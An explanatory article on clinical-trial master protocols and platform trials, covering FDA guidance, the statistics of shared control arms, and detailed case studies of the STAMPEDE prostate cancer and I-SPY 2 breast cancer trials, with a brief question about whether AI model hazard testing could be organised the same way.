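# Master protocols and platform trials: adding and dropping arms under one agreed framework, and whether AI evaluation could work the same way

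## What a master protocol is and why trials share one

A master protocol is a single plan for a clinical trial that contains several smaller studies. Researchers use it to test several drugs in one disease, one drug in several diseases, or a mixture of these. The studies use the same hospitals, the same measurements and often the same comparison group. A platform trial is the open-ended version, in which drugs can enter or leave while the trial runs. The older practice is to write a separate protocol for each drug and find new sites, a new oversight committee and new placebo patients each time.

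### How an ordinary trial works

A company that wants to know whether a new drug slows a disease writes a protocol, a document that specifies who may join the trial, what they will take, what the doctors will measure and how the statisticians will analyse it. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reads the protocol and the consent form and decides whether the study protects its participants. The company, known as the sponsor, also sends the protocol to a regulator. In the United States, it does this through an Investigational New Drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The committee and the regulator each review a particular document, so later substantive changes to it, called protocol amendments, go back to them.

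A computer then assigns each participant at random to an arm, a group of people who all get the same treatment. One arm gets the drug, and the control arm gets a placebo or usual care. Randomisation removes systematic differences between the arms, including in traits that nobody thought to record. Where they can, researchers also make the trial double-blind by hiding the assignment from participants, doctors and sponsor staff, because people who know who is on the drug may treat or judge those participants differently. At the end, statisticians compare the arms on the endpoint, an outcome specified in advance in the protocol, such as survival or a score on a disability scale.

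Chance alone will sometimes make a useless drug look good. Concluding that such a drug works is a type I error, and statisticians usually design the analysis to keep its probability at 5% or less. The opposite mistake is missing a drug that works. A trial's power is its chance of avoiding that mistake, and it grows with the number of participants.

Long trials often include an interim analysis, a planned look at the data before the end. Researchers can then stop early if the drug plainly works, or stop for futility if it is too unlikely to succeed to justify continuing. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) describes two risks of looking early. (Regulators and drug companies drafted it together through the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns technical rules across countries.) If researchers change the size of a trial because of the effect they see partway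 through, and then analyse the result as if the size had been fixed from the start, the probability of a type I error can more than double. Stopping early for success also tends to exaggerate the drug's effect, since trials stop when the data happen to be extreme.

These decisions require someone to see the results by arm, so that job goes to an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no other role in the trial and do not work for the sponsor. The people running the trial should not see these results. Investigators who hear that the early results look weak may treat a noisy estimate as conclusive and recruit less eagerly, and participants may drop out. The trial can then fail to answer its question even if the drug works.

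### Umbrella, basket and platform trials

The standard American definitions are in the FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft guidance that the agency issued on 24 June 2026 to replace a December 2023 draft. Such guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding.

The FDA defines a master protocol as a protocol with multiple substudies that together evaluate one or more drugs in one or more diseases. The substudies may have different objectives, and each evaluates a single drug in a single disease or disease subtype. Testing four drugs in one disease therefore takes four substudies, as does testing one drug in four kinds of cancer.

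The agency then names three types of trial that can use such a protocol:

- An umbrella trial evaluates multiple drugs at the same time in one disease.
- A basket trial evaluates one drug in several diseases or disease subtypes.
- A platform trial evaluates multiple drugs in one or more diseases in an ongoing manner, with drugs entering or leaving.

The labels overlap because a platform trial that tests several drugs in several diseases has both umbrella and basket features. A platform trial differs from an umbrella trial in having a procedure for changing its list of drugs over time.

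The FDA's draft mainly concerns randomised trials that will help to support a drug's approval, and for those the FDA expects each drug to have already been tested in humans. Each new arm has its own file, including laboratory findings, manufacturing specifications and earlier clinical data, and the master protocol's application refers to that file. The master protocol therefore never has to show on its own that a new drug is fit to test.

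### Adaptive trials and platform trials

Many platform trials also have adaptive features, but the two concepts are distinct. In the FDA's E20 draft, an adaptive design is one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim data from the trial's own participants. The sponsor has to write the possible modifications into the protocol before the trial starts.

A company that cannot decide between two doses can start a trial with both doses and a control arm, look at the data partway through, drop one dose and continue with the other. Because both doses are known from the first day, the statisticians can simulate the whole trial many times in advance, under various assumptions about the drug, and report how often the design keeps the worse dose or ends in a false positive.

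Suppose that two years into a trial, a different laboratory produces a promising drug. The protocol did not name it, and the reason for adding it has nothing to do with the interim data. The E20 draft does not cover this case, because its scope excludes both unplanned modifications and design changes "based entirely on emerging information from a source external to the trial", as the FDA puts it. The organisers of a platform trial expect new drugs to emerge this way. They write a substudy for the new drug and, in the US, usually submit it to the regulator as a protocol amendment.

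An adaptive trial changes according to rules set in advance, and a platform trial can also add arms that nobody had named at the start. The same trial may do both, dropping arms for futility under a rule in the original protocol and adding new ones by amendment. Statisticians can work out a rule's error rates before the first participant enrols. They are less certain about the effects of adding arms, because they can simulate these only by guessing how many arms will be added, when, and how well the drugs will work.

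The organisers can settle the hospitals, visit schedule, measurements, central randomisation system and monitoring committee early, because these do not depend on which drug is being tested. They can set the dose, the side effects to watch for and any special exclusions only once they know the drug. For example, they may need to exclude people with poor kidney function if the drug can harm the kidneys.

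### The arithmetic of a shared control arm

Much of the statistical case for a master protocol comes from sharing a control arm. The FDA gives an example with 600 participants and four drugs, which we can compare with dividing the same 600 people among four separate trials.

To judge one drug, statisticians take the average outcome in its arm and subtract the average outcome among the controls. That difference is uncertain because both averages come from limited numbers of people. Write σ² for the variance of a single participant's outcome, and assume that it is the same in every arm. With n₁ people on the drug and n₀ on control, the variance of the difference is

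σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

and a smaller figure means a sharper comparison.

Four separate trials would get 150 people each, 75 on the drug and 75 on control. The variance of each comparison would be σ²(1/75 + 1/75), or about 0.0267σ². If the four drugs share one control arm, with 120 people in each of the five arms, the variance falls to σ²(1/120 + 1/120), or about 0.0167σ². The best split puts 200 people on control and 100 on each drug, which lowers the variance to σ²(1/100 + 1/200), or 0.0150σ².

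| Design for 600 people and four drugs | On each drug | Controls in each comparison | Total on control | Variance of each comparison | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate two-arm trials | 75 | 75 | 300 | 0.0267σ² | 80% |
| Shared control, equal arms | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0.0167σ² | 94% |
| Shared control, optimal split | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0.0150σ² | 96% |

The last column is calculated assuming each drug has an effect just large enough for a separate trial to detect it 80% of the time at a two-sided 5% significance level. The other two figures follow from the variances.

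Most of the gain comes from sharing a control group. Moving from separate trials to equal arms with a shared control cuts the variance by 37.5%, and the optimal split cuts the remaining variance by another 10%. Separate trials would need about 1,067 participants to match the precision that the optimal split gets from 600. The FDA explains the benefit of the optimal split by the number of people in each comparison, which is 300 instead of the 240 in equal arms. This makes the improvement look bigger than it is, because groups of unequal size are less efficient per person, so 25% more people in each comparison reduce the variance by only 10%.

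The 200/100 split comes from a general rule. Let there be N participants and k drugs, and let a fraction p of the participants go to control. The control arm then has Np people and each drug arm has N(1 − p)/k. Leaving out σ², the variance of each comparison is

f(p) = k / [N(1 − p)] + 1 / (Np)

Raising p shrinks the second term, because the control arm grows, and swells the first, because the drug arms get smaller. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

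f′(p) = k / [N(1 − p)²] − 1 / (Np²) = 0

This gives kp² = (1 − p)². Taking square roots, √k × p = 1 − p, and so

p = 1 / (1 + √k)

The second derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this value of p gives a minimum. At this value, the ratio of the control arm to any one drug arm, Np divided by N(1 − p)/k, is √k. With four drugs, the control arm should be twice the size of each drug arm, or a third of the 600.

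When k drugs share one control arm, each person on control serves in all k comparisons, while a person on a drug serves in only one. This favors a larger control arm, but each extra person in an arm adds less precision than the one before, so the best ratio of the control arm to each drug arm is √k rather than k.

Putting the optimal p into the formula gives a variance of (1 + √k)²σ²/N, compared with 4kσ²/N for separate trials. With four drugs, these are 9σ²/600 and 16σ²/600. As the number of drugs grows, the variance with a shared control arm approaches a quarter of the variance with separate trials, so sharing can never remove more than three quarters of it. But if the total stays at 600, adding a fifth drug raises the variance of every comparison by about 16%. A platform trial avoids this by continuing to recruit.

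Participants also have a better chance of getting a drug. Under the optimal split, one person in three goes to control, compared with one in two in an ordinary two-arm trial with equal groups. The better odds should make recruiting easier, which matters most where patients are scarce.

The derivation assumes that all the drugs start together, but in a platform trial they don't. In one scheme in the FDA's draft, a trial with two drugs and a control assigns people in the ratio √2 : 1 : 1 (control first), then switches to √3 : 1 : 1 : 1 when a third drug arrives. The switch lowers a participant's chance of being assigned to control from about 41% to 37%. If patients who enrol later also tend to do better or worse than earlier ones, pooling everybody would mix that change into the drug's estimated effect. So statisticians have to account for the separate periods, for example by comparing drug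 and control within each period before combining the results. The FDA generally advises against using control participants from before a late drug's arrival in that drug's main comparison. Staggered starts also make the optimal ratio harder to derive, since it can depend on how much the drugs overlap in time.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group for drug companies, asked the FDA for more guidance on how sponsors should update the odds of assignment when they add or stop an arm (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*).

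A shared control arm also makes the drugs' results correlated. If the people on control happen to do badly, all four drugs look better than they are. The FDA points out that the expected number of type I errors is the same as in separate trials, but the errors are more likely to occur together, so the chance of at least one (the family-wise error rate) goes down and the chance of several at once goes up. A larger control arm is less likely to be badly unrepresentative, which is a second reason to favour it.

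### What sharing costs

The FDA names three costs: a longer start-up, harder blinding and a good deal more coordination.

The start-up takes longer because more has to be agreed before anyone enrols. The FDA wants each master protocol submitted as a new application and warns that sponsors may need several meetings before they submit it. There must also be enough drugs to justify the effort. Gregory Levin, an FDA statistician, said in the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that a late-stage umbrella or platform trial needs several promising drugs that have already been through early testing for tolerability and dose, and that many rare diseases may not have them. Yet rare diseases are among the settings where a smaller placebo group would help most.

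Blinding is simple with one pill and one matching placebo. With three drugs given as a daily tablet, a weekly injection and a monthly infusion, the most rigorous method is to give every participant all three forms, either as three placebos or as one real drug and two placebos. However, the burden on participants grows with each new drug. The alternative is partial blinding, in which participants know which drug's substudy they are in but not whether they are getting the drug or its placebo. The shared control arm then mixes people who took placebo tablets with people who had placebo injections. This hardly matters for some outcomes, but it does for soreness at the injection site, so the FDA would compare an injected drug on that outcome only with the controls who had injections.

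Reporting one substudy's results can also reveal something about another's. Suppose two drugs enter a trial together, and each drug's final analysis is due after a set number of deaths in its comparison with the control. One drug's comparison reaches that number first, and the sponsor announces that the drug beat the control. Anyone following the trial can infer that even fewer patients have died on the other drug, so it may well be effective too. Doctors and patients may then change what they do while the second comparison is still running. The FDA therefore asks sponsors and monitoring committees to plan, before the trial starts, who may see which data and how to report one drug's results without revealing another's.

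The organisation that runs the master protocol may be separate from the companies that own the drugs, and safety reports have to pass quickly between all of them, the investigators and the regulator. Hospitals also do some of this coordination. According to Al-Faruque, the Society for Clinical Research Sites complained that the draft does not cover contracts, staffing and the handling of consent forms at each site, which in its view decide whether anyone can carry out these designs as written. It also asked how sponsors choose which hospitals offer which arms, and whether the choice favours large institutions. The society is an interested party, but the gap is real, because the draft gives far more detail on allocation ratios than on who does the work when a new arm opens.

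### What can be agreed in advance

Sponsors accept these costs at the beginning so that each later drug will be quicker and cheaper to test. This works only if later drugs can use what the organisers settled before knowing about them. A shared visit schedule is easy to reuse, but a shared endpoint is harder because a new drug may act on a different aspect of the disease. Nobody can judge the safety of an unknown drug in advance.

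Developers of AI models have a similar problem. They test their models for particular hazard categories (kinds of severe harm, such as cyberattack), but a new hazard may become apparent after they have designed the tests, or while a model is still in training. Which parts of a trial plan do sponsors, ethics committees and regulators agree in advance, and which parts have to wait for the new arm? Could a plan for testing AI models add new hazards the same way?

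## STAMPEDE: adding and dropping treatments in a running trial

STAMPEDE is a trial in Britain and Switzerland for men with advanced prostate cancer who are starting long-term hormone therapy. Its name stands for Systemic Therapy in Advancing or Metastatic Prostate Cancer: Evaluation of Drug Efficacy. The trial opened in October 2005 with a control arm and five experimental arms. Between 2011 and 2017 its organisers, at the Medical Research Council's Clinical Trials Unit in London, added five more treatments. The unit's staff published detailed accounts of how they made these changes, which show what work the shared protocol saved them and what they had to repeat each time.

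### The treatments and the survival results

Hormone therapy deprives a prostate tumour of testosterone, but in most men it eventually stops working. A few drugs were already known to help at that later stage, and the organisers wanted to know whether men would live longer if they took such drugs from the start. The five original experimental arms used three drugs: docetaxel, a chemotherapy; zoledronic acid, which protects bone; and celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory. Three arms tested one drug each, and the other two combined zoledronic acid with docetaxel or with celecoxib. Everyone also had standard care. The trial had no blinding, which matters less when the main outcome is death. It assigned two men to the control arm for every one in each experimental arm, close to the ratio of √5 (about 2.2) that the square-root rule gives for five treatments.

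According to *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020), STAMPEDE first added abiraterone, a newer hormone drug, in November 2011. It then added radiotherapy to the prostate in January 2013, for men whose cancer had already spread when doctors found it, and abiraterone combined with another hormone drug, enzalutamide, in July 2014. The trial added the diabetes drug metformin in September 2016 and oestradiol given through the skin, as an alternative to the usual hormone therapy, in June 2017. By 2019 it had recruited more than 10,000 men, according to *Changing platforms without stopping the train* (Hague, Townsend and colleagues, 2019).

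The survival results below are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that, at any given time, men on the treatment were dying at three quarters of the rate of men on control. The first three rows come from *Addition of docetaxel, zoledronic acid, or both to first-line long-term hormone therapy* (James, Sydes and colleagues, 2016), which reports on 2,962 men. The abiraterone figures, for 1,917 men, come from the review *Recent trends in the management of advanced prostate cancer*.

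| Added to standard care | Survival, treatment against control | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Docetaxel | Median 81 months against 71 | 0.78 (0.66–0.93) |
| Zoledronic acid | Median not yet reached, against 71 months | 0.94 (0.79–1.11) |
| Docetaxel and zoledronic acid | Median 76 months against 71 | 0.82 (0.69–0.97) |
| Abiraterone | 83% alive at three years against 76% | 0.63 (0.52–0.76) |

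Of the men who took docetaxel, 52% had a severe side effect or other serious medical problem, compared with 32% of those on standard care. James and colleagues still concluded that docetaxel should become part of standard care for men fit enough to take it, and that zoledronic acid should not.

Among 2,061 men, radiotherapy delayed the return or spread of the cancer but did not lengthen life overall, according to the summary in *Trends in Primary- and Metastasis-Directed Radiotherapy Uptake and Survival*. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of additional local prostate radio therapy in metastatic prostate cancer* reports that a secondary analysis found longer survival in men with three or fewer tumours in their bones.

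### Three hurdles and a final test

In 2011 the organisers closed the two celecoxib arms to new patients. They kept tracking the men already in those arms and later published the survival results in *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer*. The closure followed from the trial's four-stage version of the multi-arm multi-stage design, which drops weak treatments early so that new patients go to the stronger ones. In *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011) trace the design to a two-stage version that Royston's group proposed in 2003.

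Deaths accumulate too slowly to guide early decisions. The final analysis needed about 400 deaths in the control arm, and its data ran to March 2015, more than nine years after the trial opened. For the first three stages, the statisticians therefore used an intermediate outcome called failure-free survival, which is the time until the cancer progresses, the man dies of it, or his level of prostate-specific antigen (a protein measured in the blood) rises by a set amount. The planners assumed that half the control patients would have one of these events within two years, while median survival would be four to five years.

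Each stage then works in the same way. The statisticians wait until a set number of control patients have had an event, compare each experimental arm with the control arm, and check whether the hazard ratio is low enough. The experimental arms are not compared with one another. An arm that misses the mark stops recruiting, and the mark gets harder to reach as the data accumulate. Sydes, Parmar and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible trial design in practice*, give the settings for the original arms:

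| Stage | Outcome | Control-arm events needed | Hazard ratio needed | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 114 | 1.00 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 215 | 0.92 | 25% | 95% |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | 0.89 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | Overall survival | 400 | Final significance test | 2.5% | 90% |

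Here a good drug is one with a true hazard ratio of 0.75, and a useless drug has no effect on the outcome in that row. To pass the first hurdle, a drug only has to look no worse than standard care. At the third, the committee may stop a drug with an observed hazard ratio of 0.90, even though it looks somewhat better than standard care, because an effect that small is unlikely to reach the size the trial is designed to detect.

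Interim analyses reduce power somewhat. If the four stages were independent, an effective drug would pass them all with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 77%. Because later analyses include the earlier data, a drug that passes one stage is more likely to pass the next, and the actual probability is 83%. A separate trial with only the final test would have 90% power.

Counting events only in the control arm lets the organisers predict the date of the next analysis without learning anything about how the treatments are doing.

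The design assumes that any treatment that lengthens life will first delay failure by at least as large a proportion. If a drug prolonged life without delaying failure that much, the trial could drop it by mistake. Keeping a drug that doesn't prolong life is less serious, because the final survival analysis would show that it doesn't work. Zoledronic acid, for example, passed all three intermediate analyses and then showed no survival benefit.

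The formal rules cover only failure. The organisers had no numerical threshold for declaring success early, preferring the principle that a trial should report early only if the result would convince sceptics as well as supporters. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* explains their reasoning. The rules are also based on results to date, whereas I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, drops drugs based on a forecast of how they would do in a later trial.

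### Stopping celecoxib

At the first analysis, in March 2010, every arm passed. At the second, a year later, celecoxib's hazard ratio was 0.98, above the 0.92 cutoff for continuing. The data monitoring committee met on 31 March 2011 and recommended closing both celecoxib arms. The trial's steering committee, which makes the decision, agreed on 6 April.

By that afternoon the staff had removed both arms from the randomisation system and emailed every hospital. The next day they phoned each hospital's lead investigator. They could move this fast because they had spent months on "what if" questions and had drafted versions of the patient information sheet for different outcomes. They had also sent the hospitals a letter in which the regulator confirmed that stopping an arm for lack of benefit was part of the approved design and needed no new approval. A few hospitals asked about using documents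 that nobody seemed to have approved, and the letter resolved this. Recruitment hardly changed, going from 47 men in the four weeks before to 42 in the four weeks after.

The shared protocol complicated the announcement. The committee released the results for celecoxib alone but held back those for celecoxib with zoledronic acid, because two other arms containing zoledronic acid were still recruiting.

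### Adding abiraterone and the later treatments

Adding a treatment took much longer than dropping one. The drug added later that year had been in preparation since early 2010, whereas seven men who had just been assigned to celecoxib alone could rejoin the trial as new patients within weeks, and five did.

The team began formal talks with Janssen, abiraterone's manufacturer, in March 2010. Janssen was still running its own trial in men whose hormone therapy had failed, so the plans depended on that trial's result. In July 2010 Cancer Research UK, the charity that was STAMPEDE's main funder, organised a scientific review by outside experts. In *This is a platform alteration*, an account of the work from the trial managers' side, Schiavone, Bathia and colleagues (2019) insist that the scientific case for an added treatment must be as strong as for a new trial. The unit's criteria also require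 that the new arm leave enough patients for the existing ones. STAMPEDE could meet that requirement because it was recruiting about 700 men a year against a planned 500.

Cancer Research UK had no procedure for reviewing the addition of a treatment to a trial it already funded, so the charity and the trial team created one, with its own form. Companies supplied their drugs and paid for distribution, but radiotherapy and metformin had no obvious commercial partner, so the charity extended its grant to cover them. Before the radiotherapy arm opened, Sydes and colleagues, who were part of the trial team, estimated that testing radiotherapy inside STAMPEDE would cost about 60% as much as a separate trial.

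The team and Janssen spent much of the following year arranging the supply of abiraterone, which meant settling the dose, deliveries, safety reporting and contracts. Supply went worse for the combination of enzalutamide and abiraterone, because the unit had to hold a public tender for a distributor, which took more than 200 days. Such a delay can hurt a platform trial in a way it could not hurt a separate trial, because the existing arms may fill up before the new one is ready. For six months before metformin was added, STAMPEDE was recruiting for only one treatment, which was open to just some of the men the trial normally took.

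The protocol then needed new text on the rationale, eligibility, treatment and statistics. STAMPEDE keeps everything in one document and trims the passages on closed arms. The same unit's bowel cancer trial, FOCUS4, has a master protocol with a separate module for each comparison. The modules make things easier for hospitals that offer only some of the treatments, but the ethics committee initially refused to accept the submission because of its structure. The team had to restructure the application to show that FOCUS4 was one trial, and began writing "comparison" everywhere instead of "trial" or "sub-trial".

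Legal requirements for such an amendment differ between countries. In Britain, the team submitted the addition of abiraterone in late August 2011 as a substantial amendment to the existing protocol. The ethics committee approved it in September and the regulator in October, within its 35-day limit, and neither asked for changes.

Each hospital still had to give its own permission. The team had already begun training staff at regional meetings, and set 15 November as the day for every hospital to switch to the new protocol. On that day 83 of 104 hospitals were ready, and the rest had to suspend recruitment until they were. The Swiss hospitals also stopped, because their coordinating group had chosen to wait for the British launch before seeking approval. These interruptions are a drawback of the shared control arm, because STAMPEDE assigns men to all the open treatments through one randomisation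 system and every hospital has to change over together. In FOCUS4, where each biomarker-defined group has its own control arm, a hospital that is late with one treatment can keep recruiting to the others.

The data systems caused more trouble than the approvals. Hague and colleagues explain that the unit chose STAMPEDE's database in 2005 without knowing that it would have to hold data on a series of later treatments. By 2013 its single table held over 12 million data points and had become so slow that the staff split it into five copies. They added three more for the treatments that joined in 2016 and 2017. The staff also redesigned the forms, because the original ones stopped recording side effects once a man's cancer progressed and one new treatment continued beyond that point. Another treatment required data on heart and metabolic problems that nobody had been collecting. The staff had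 to collect this data from new control patients as well, so that the two groups would be comparable.

The randomisation system keeps a running tally of patient characteristics in each arm and assigns most new patients to whichever arm would balance the tallies. Each time a treatment is added, the staff reset the tallies to zero. For metformin, they also had to exclude men with diabetes. Once, the team fell behind while an important analysis was due for another arm, and completed forms for a new treatment arrived before the database could accept them.

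Adding abiraterone took 18 months from first idea to first patient by the team's own account, though the dates it gives, March 2010 to November 2011, are 20 months apart. The team had signed off the protocol less than four months before the first patient joined. This may have been quicker than usual. Across STAMPEDE and two other British platform trials, the median time from the first meeting about a new arm to the first open hospital was 30 months, with a range of 12 to 35. Love, Cafferty and colleagues (2022), who report these estimates in *Practical guidance for running late-phase platform protocols for clinical trials*, concede that adding an arm may be no faster than starting a separate trial.

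The time saving comes when treatments are added later. STAMPEDE took five years to get its first 80 hospitals recruiting, but less than three months to get 80 recruiting to the abiraterone comparison. This contrast somewhat overstates the saving, because the organisers deliberately limited the number of hospitals for the first 18 months. Even so, starting with 83 hospitals on one day would be remarkable for a new trial.

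The abiraterone comparison uses only men who joined while abiraterone was available, so it excludes control patients from before November 2011. The trial's history supports this choice, because the organisers had updated standard care five times by 2022, partly in response to STAMPEDE's own findings. Rewriting the protocol to account for one of those findings, the docetaxel result, delayed the start of metformin.

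### Should a trial with many arms face a stricter test?

In each comparison in STAMPEDE's final stage, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing effective. The test is one-sided, so this figure counts only errors in the drug's favour. If all five original treatments were useless and the comparisons were independent, the chance of no false positives would be 0.975⁵, or 88.1%. The chance of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, would therefore be 11.9%.

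The 2.5% is an upper limit. A drug with no effect at all would probably be stopped at one of the three earlier stages, and Sydes and colleagues put its chance of passing all four at 1.3%. But a drug might delay failure without improving survival, and it could easily reach the final test, so statisticians who want a guarantee use the full 2.5%.

The second reason is the shared control arm. If an experimental arm is A times the size of the control arm, which has n₀ people, the variance of its comparison is σ²(1/n₀ + 1/(An₀)). Two such comparisons have only the control group in common, which contributes σ²/n₀ to each. Dividing the shared part by the whole gives the correlation between them:

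ρ = A / (A + 1)

STAMPEDE assigned half as many patients to each original research arm as to the control arm (A = ½), so the correlation between any two comparisons with control (ρ) was ⅓. James and colleagues calculated a maximum family-wise error rate of 6.75% for their three comparisons. It would have been 7.3% if the comparisons had shared no control patients.

When a treatment joins late, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues show that this correlation must be multiplied by the fraction of control-arm information (deaths, in a survival trial) that the two comparisons share. They expected the abiraterone and radiotherapy comparisons, each with a treatment arm equal in size to its control group, to share 92 of the 267 control-arm deaths that each needed, which makes the correlation about 0.17. Radiotherapy and the original treatments would share only seven. In their simulations of two comparisons,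 the family-wise error rate stayed between 4.3% and 5% regardless of when the second treatment joined; the number of treatments affects the rate far more than the timing does.

Sharing a control arm has a bigger effect on the chance of false positives occurring together. Suppose two useless drugs start at the same time in a trial with three arms of equal size. Compared with separate trials, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 4.9% to about 4.5%, but the chance that both results are false positives rises from 0.06% to about 0.5%.

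The argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that a trial with more arms has more chances to produce a false success, and people who rely on its results should know that the overall risk is limited. Reviewers applied this argument to RAMPART, a kidney cancer trial with two initial treatments and a third that would join at least two years later. They required a one-sided family-wise error rate of 2.5% whether or not the third treatment ever joined, which left 0.97% for each comparison. Allowing for the third treatment in this way can delay results for the first two. If it never joined, their comparisons could each use 1.5%, and their final analyses could take place roughly ten and four months sooner.

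Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, who work at the unit that runs STAMPEDE, reply that nobody would correct for testing several drugs in separate trials, so the same drugs should not be penalised for sharing a protocol. They make an exception for closely related questions, such as different doses of one drug. Their argument seems right about the number of errors, since sharing does not increase it. Errors occurring together remain a concern, but correcting the family-wise rate is a poor remedy because sharing lowers that rate. A correction that took sharing into account would therefore be more lenient than one for separate trials.

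Correction is also awkward because nobody knows in advance how many treatments will join the trial or when, as Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*. If statisticians tighten the threshold for the existing arms each time a treatment joins, those arms need more patients. They then run for longer and overlap more with the new arm, which changes the calculation again. One alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive findings that are false, but regulators had not broadly accepted this when Lee and colleagues wrote.

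The FDA largely sides with the trialists. Its 2026 draft generally does not recommend correcting across different drugs in a master protocol, on the grounds that each comparison has its own clinical objective and would normally have its own trial. The agency makes an exception for treatments that are "very closely related", and considers correction generally important across several doses, formulations or ways of giving the same drug. It still expects a correction when one drug has several endpoints.

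This rule is hard to apply to STAMPEDE's original arms. James and colleagues reported three comparisons, two of which included docetaxel and two of which included zoledronic acid, yet they treated the three as distinct questions and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If they had divided the usual two-sided 5% significance level equally among the three, each would have needed a p-value below 1.7%. Docetaxel alone, at 0.6%, would have met that threshold, but docetaxel with zoledronic acid, at 2.2%, would not.

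## I-SPY 2: deciding by forecast which drugs leave the trial

I-SPY 2 was an American trial of new drugs for early breast cancer. It ran from 2010 to 2022 and tested 23 treatments from 18 drug companies, as its statistician, Donald Berry, recounts in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025). STAMPEDE's organisers wanted results that would change standard care directly, but I-SPY 2 was a phase 2 trial, an earlier and smaller kind that looks for drugs worth testing in a large confirmatory (phase 3) trial. Its statisticians judged each drug by its forecast probability of success in a phase 3 trial of 300 patients.

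### Patients, endpoint and tumour types

The trial enrolled women whose tumours measured at least 2.5 centimetres and were likely to return within a few years, but had not spread to distant organs. Doctors have traditionally operated on such tumours first and given drugs afterwards. I-SPY 2 gave the drugs first (neoadjuvant treatment) so that doctors could see whether the tumour responded. Every woman had 12 weekly doses of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, then four doses of a two-drug chemotherapy, then surgery. Women in the experimental arms took a new drug alongside the paclitaxel.

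The endpoint was pathologic complete response, meaning that the pathologist finds no remaining invasive cancer in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. This result arrives about six months after a woman joins, whereas STAMPEDE waited more than nine years for its first survival results. In *Accelerating the Pace of Change*, Laura Esserman, who led the trial, and van't Veer report that women with a complete response relapsed or died at about a fifth of the rate of the others. This does not prove that a drug that produces more complete responses will also lengthen lives, because the women who respond may have had more curable tumours to begin with. The US regulator accepts the endpoint for accelerated approval, which is provisional.

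Three laboratory tests, each with two possible results, divided the tumours into eight subtypes. One test looked for excess HER2, a protein that drives growth, and another for hormone receptors. The third, MammaPrint, measured the activity of 70 genes and classed each tumour as high or very high risk. Eight small groups would be awkward for planning later trials or prescribing drugs, so the protocol also listed ten broader "signatures", such as all HER2-positive tumours, or tumours with neither excess HER2 nor hormone receptors (triple-negative). A drug could succeed in one signature even if it failed in all the others.

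### From one patient to a forecast

Park, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer*, and Rugo, Olopade and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Randomization of Veliparib–Carboplatin Treatment in Breast Cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. A laboratory tests the new patient's tumour and places it in one of the eight subtypes.
2. A computer assigns her at random to an arm. Her chance of going to control is 20%. The other 80% is divided among the open drugs in proportion to the current probability that each one beats control in her subtype.
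3. She has MRI scans before treatment, after three weeks and after 12 weeks. A statistical model turns the change in tumour volume into a probability of complete response, so her results count months before her operation.
4. After surgery, the pathologist's finding replaces that estimate.
5. Every month the statisticians recalculate each drug's forecast in all ten signatures and reset the odds of assignment.

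Response-adaptive randomisation changes each patient's odds of getting each drug as results accumulate. Suppose three drugs are available for a woman's subtype, and their probabilities of beating control are 90%, 60% and 30%. Her chances of getting them are then 40%, 27% and 13%.

A drug "graduates" when its forecast reaches 85% in at least one signature. The organisers drop it for futility if the forecast is below 10% in all ten. Otherwise it continues until 120 women have joined its arm. When a drug graduates, its arm stops recruiting at once, but the organisers keep the graduation confidential until every woman in the arm and its control group has had surgery.

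The forecast depends on Bayesian statistics, which treats an unknown quantity, such as a drug's response rate, as a set of possibilities with probabilities attached. Each new result shifts those probabilities. Here is a simplified example. Assume that 30% of women on control have a complete response, and that the new drug's true rate is 30%, 40% or 50%, each equally likely at the start. Now 20 women take the drug and ten respond. If the true rate is p, the probability of that result is proportional to

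p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰

For the three possible rates, this gives numbers in the ratio 17 : 66 : 100. Dividing each by their sum gives updated probabilities of 9.5%, 36.1% and 54.4%.

Next comes the imaginary phase 3 trial, with 150 women on the drug and 150 on control. Standard formulas give its chance of a statistically significant success at each possible rate. The forecast is the average of these chances, weighted by the updated probabilities:

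(0.095 × 2.5%) + (0.361 × 44.2%) + (0.544 × 94.6%) = 68%

The table continues the example with two more groups of ten women, in each of which six respond.

| Drug's true rate | Chance of success in phase 3 | Probability at the start | After 10 responses in 20 | After 16 in 30 | After 22 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% | 33.3% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 44.2% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 25.9% | 16.3% |
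| 50% | 94.6% | 33.3% | 54.4% | 71.8% | 83.2% |
| **Forecast** | | 47% | 68% | 79% | 86% |

The drug graduates after 40 women. After the first 20, the probability that it beats control is already about 90%, but the forecast is only 68%, because a trial of 300 would often miss a modest improvement. The rule therefore selects drugs with large effects. Even if the statisticians were certain that the drug raised the rate from 30% to 40%, the forecast would be 44% and the drug could not graduate.

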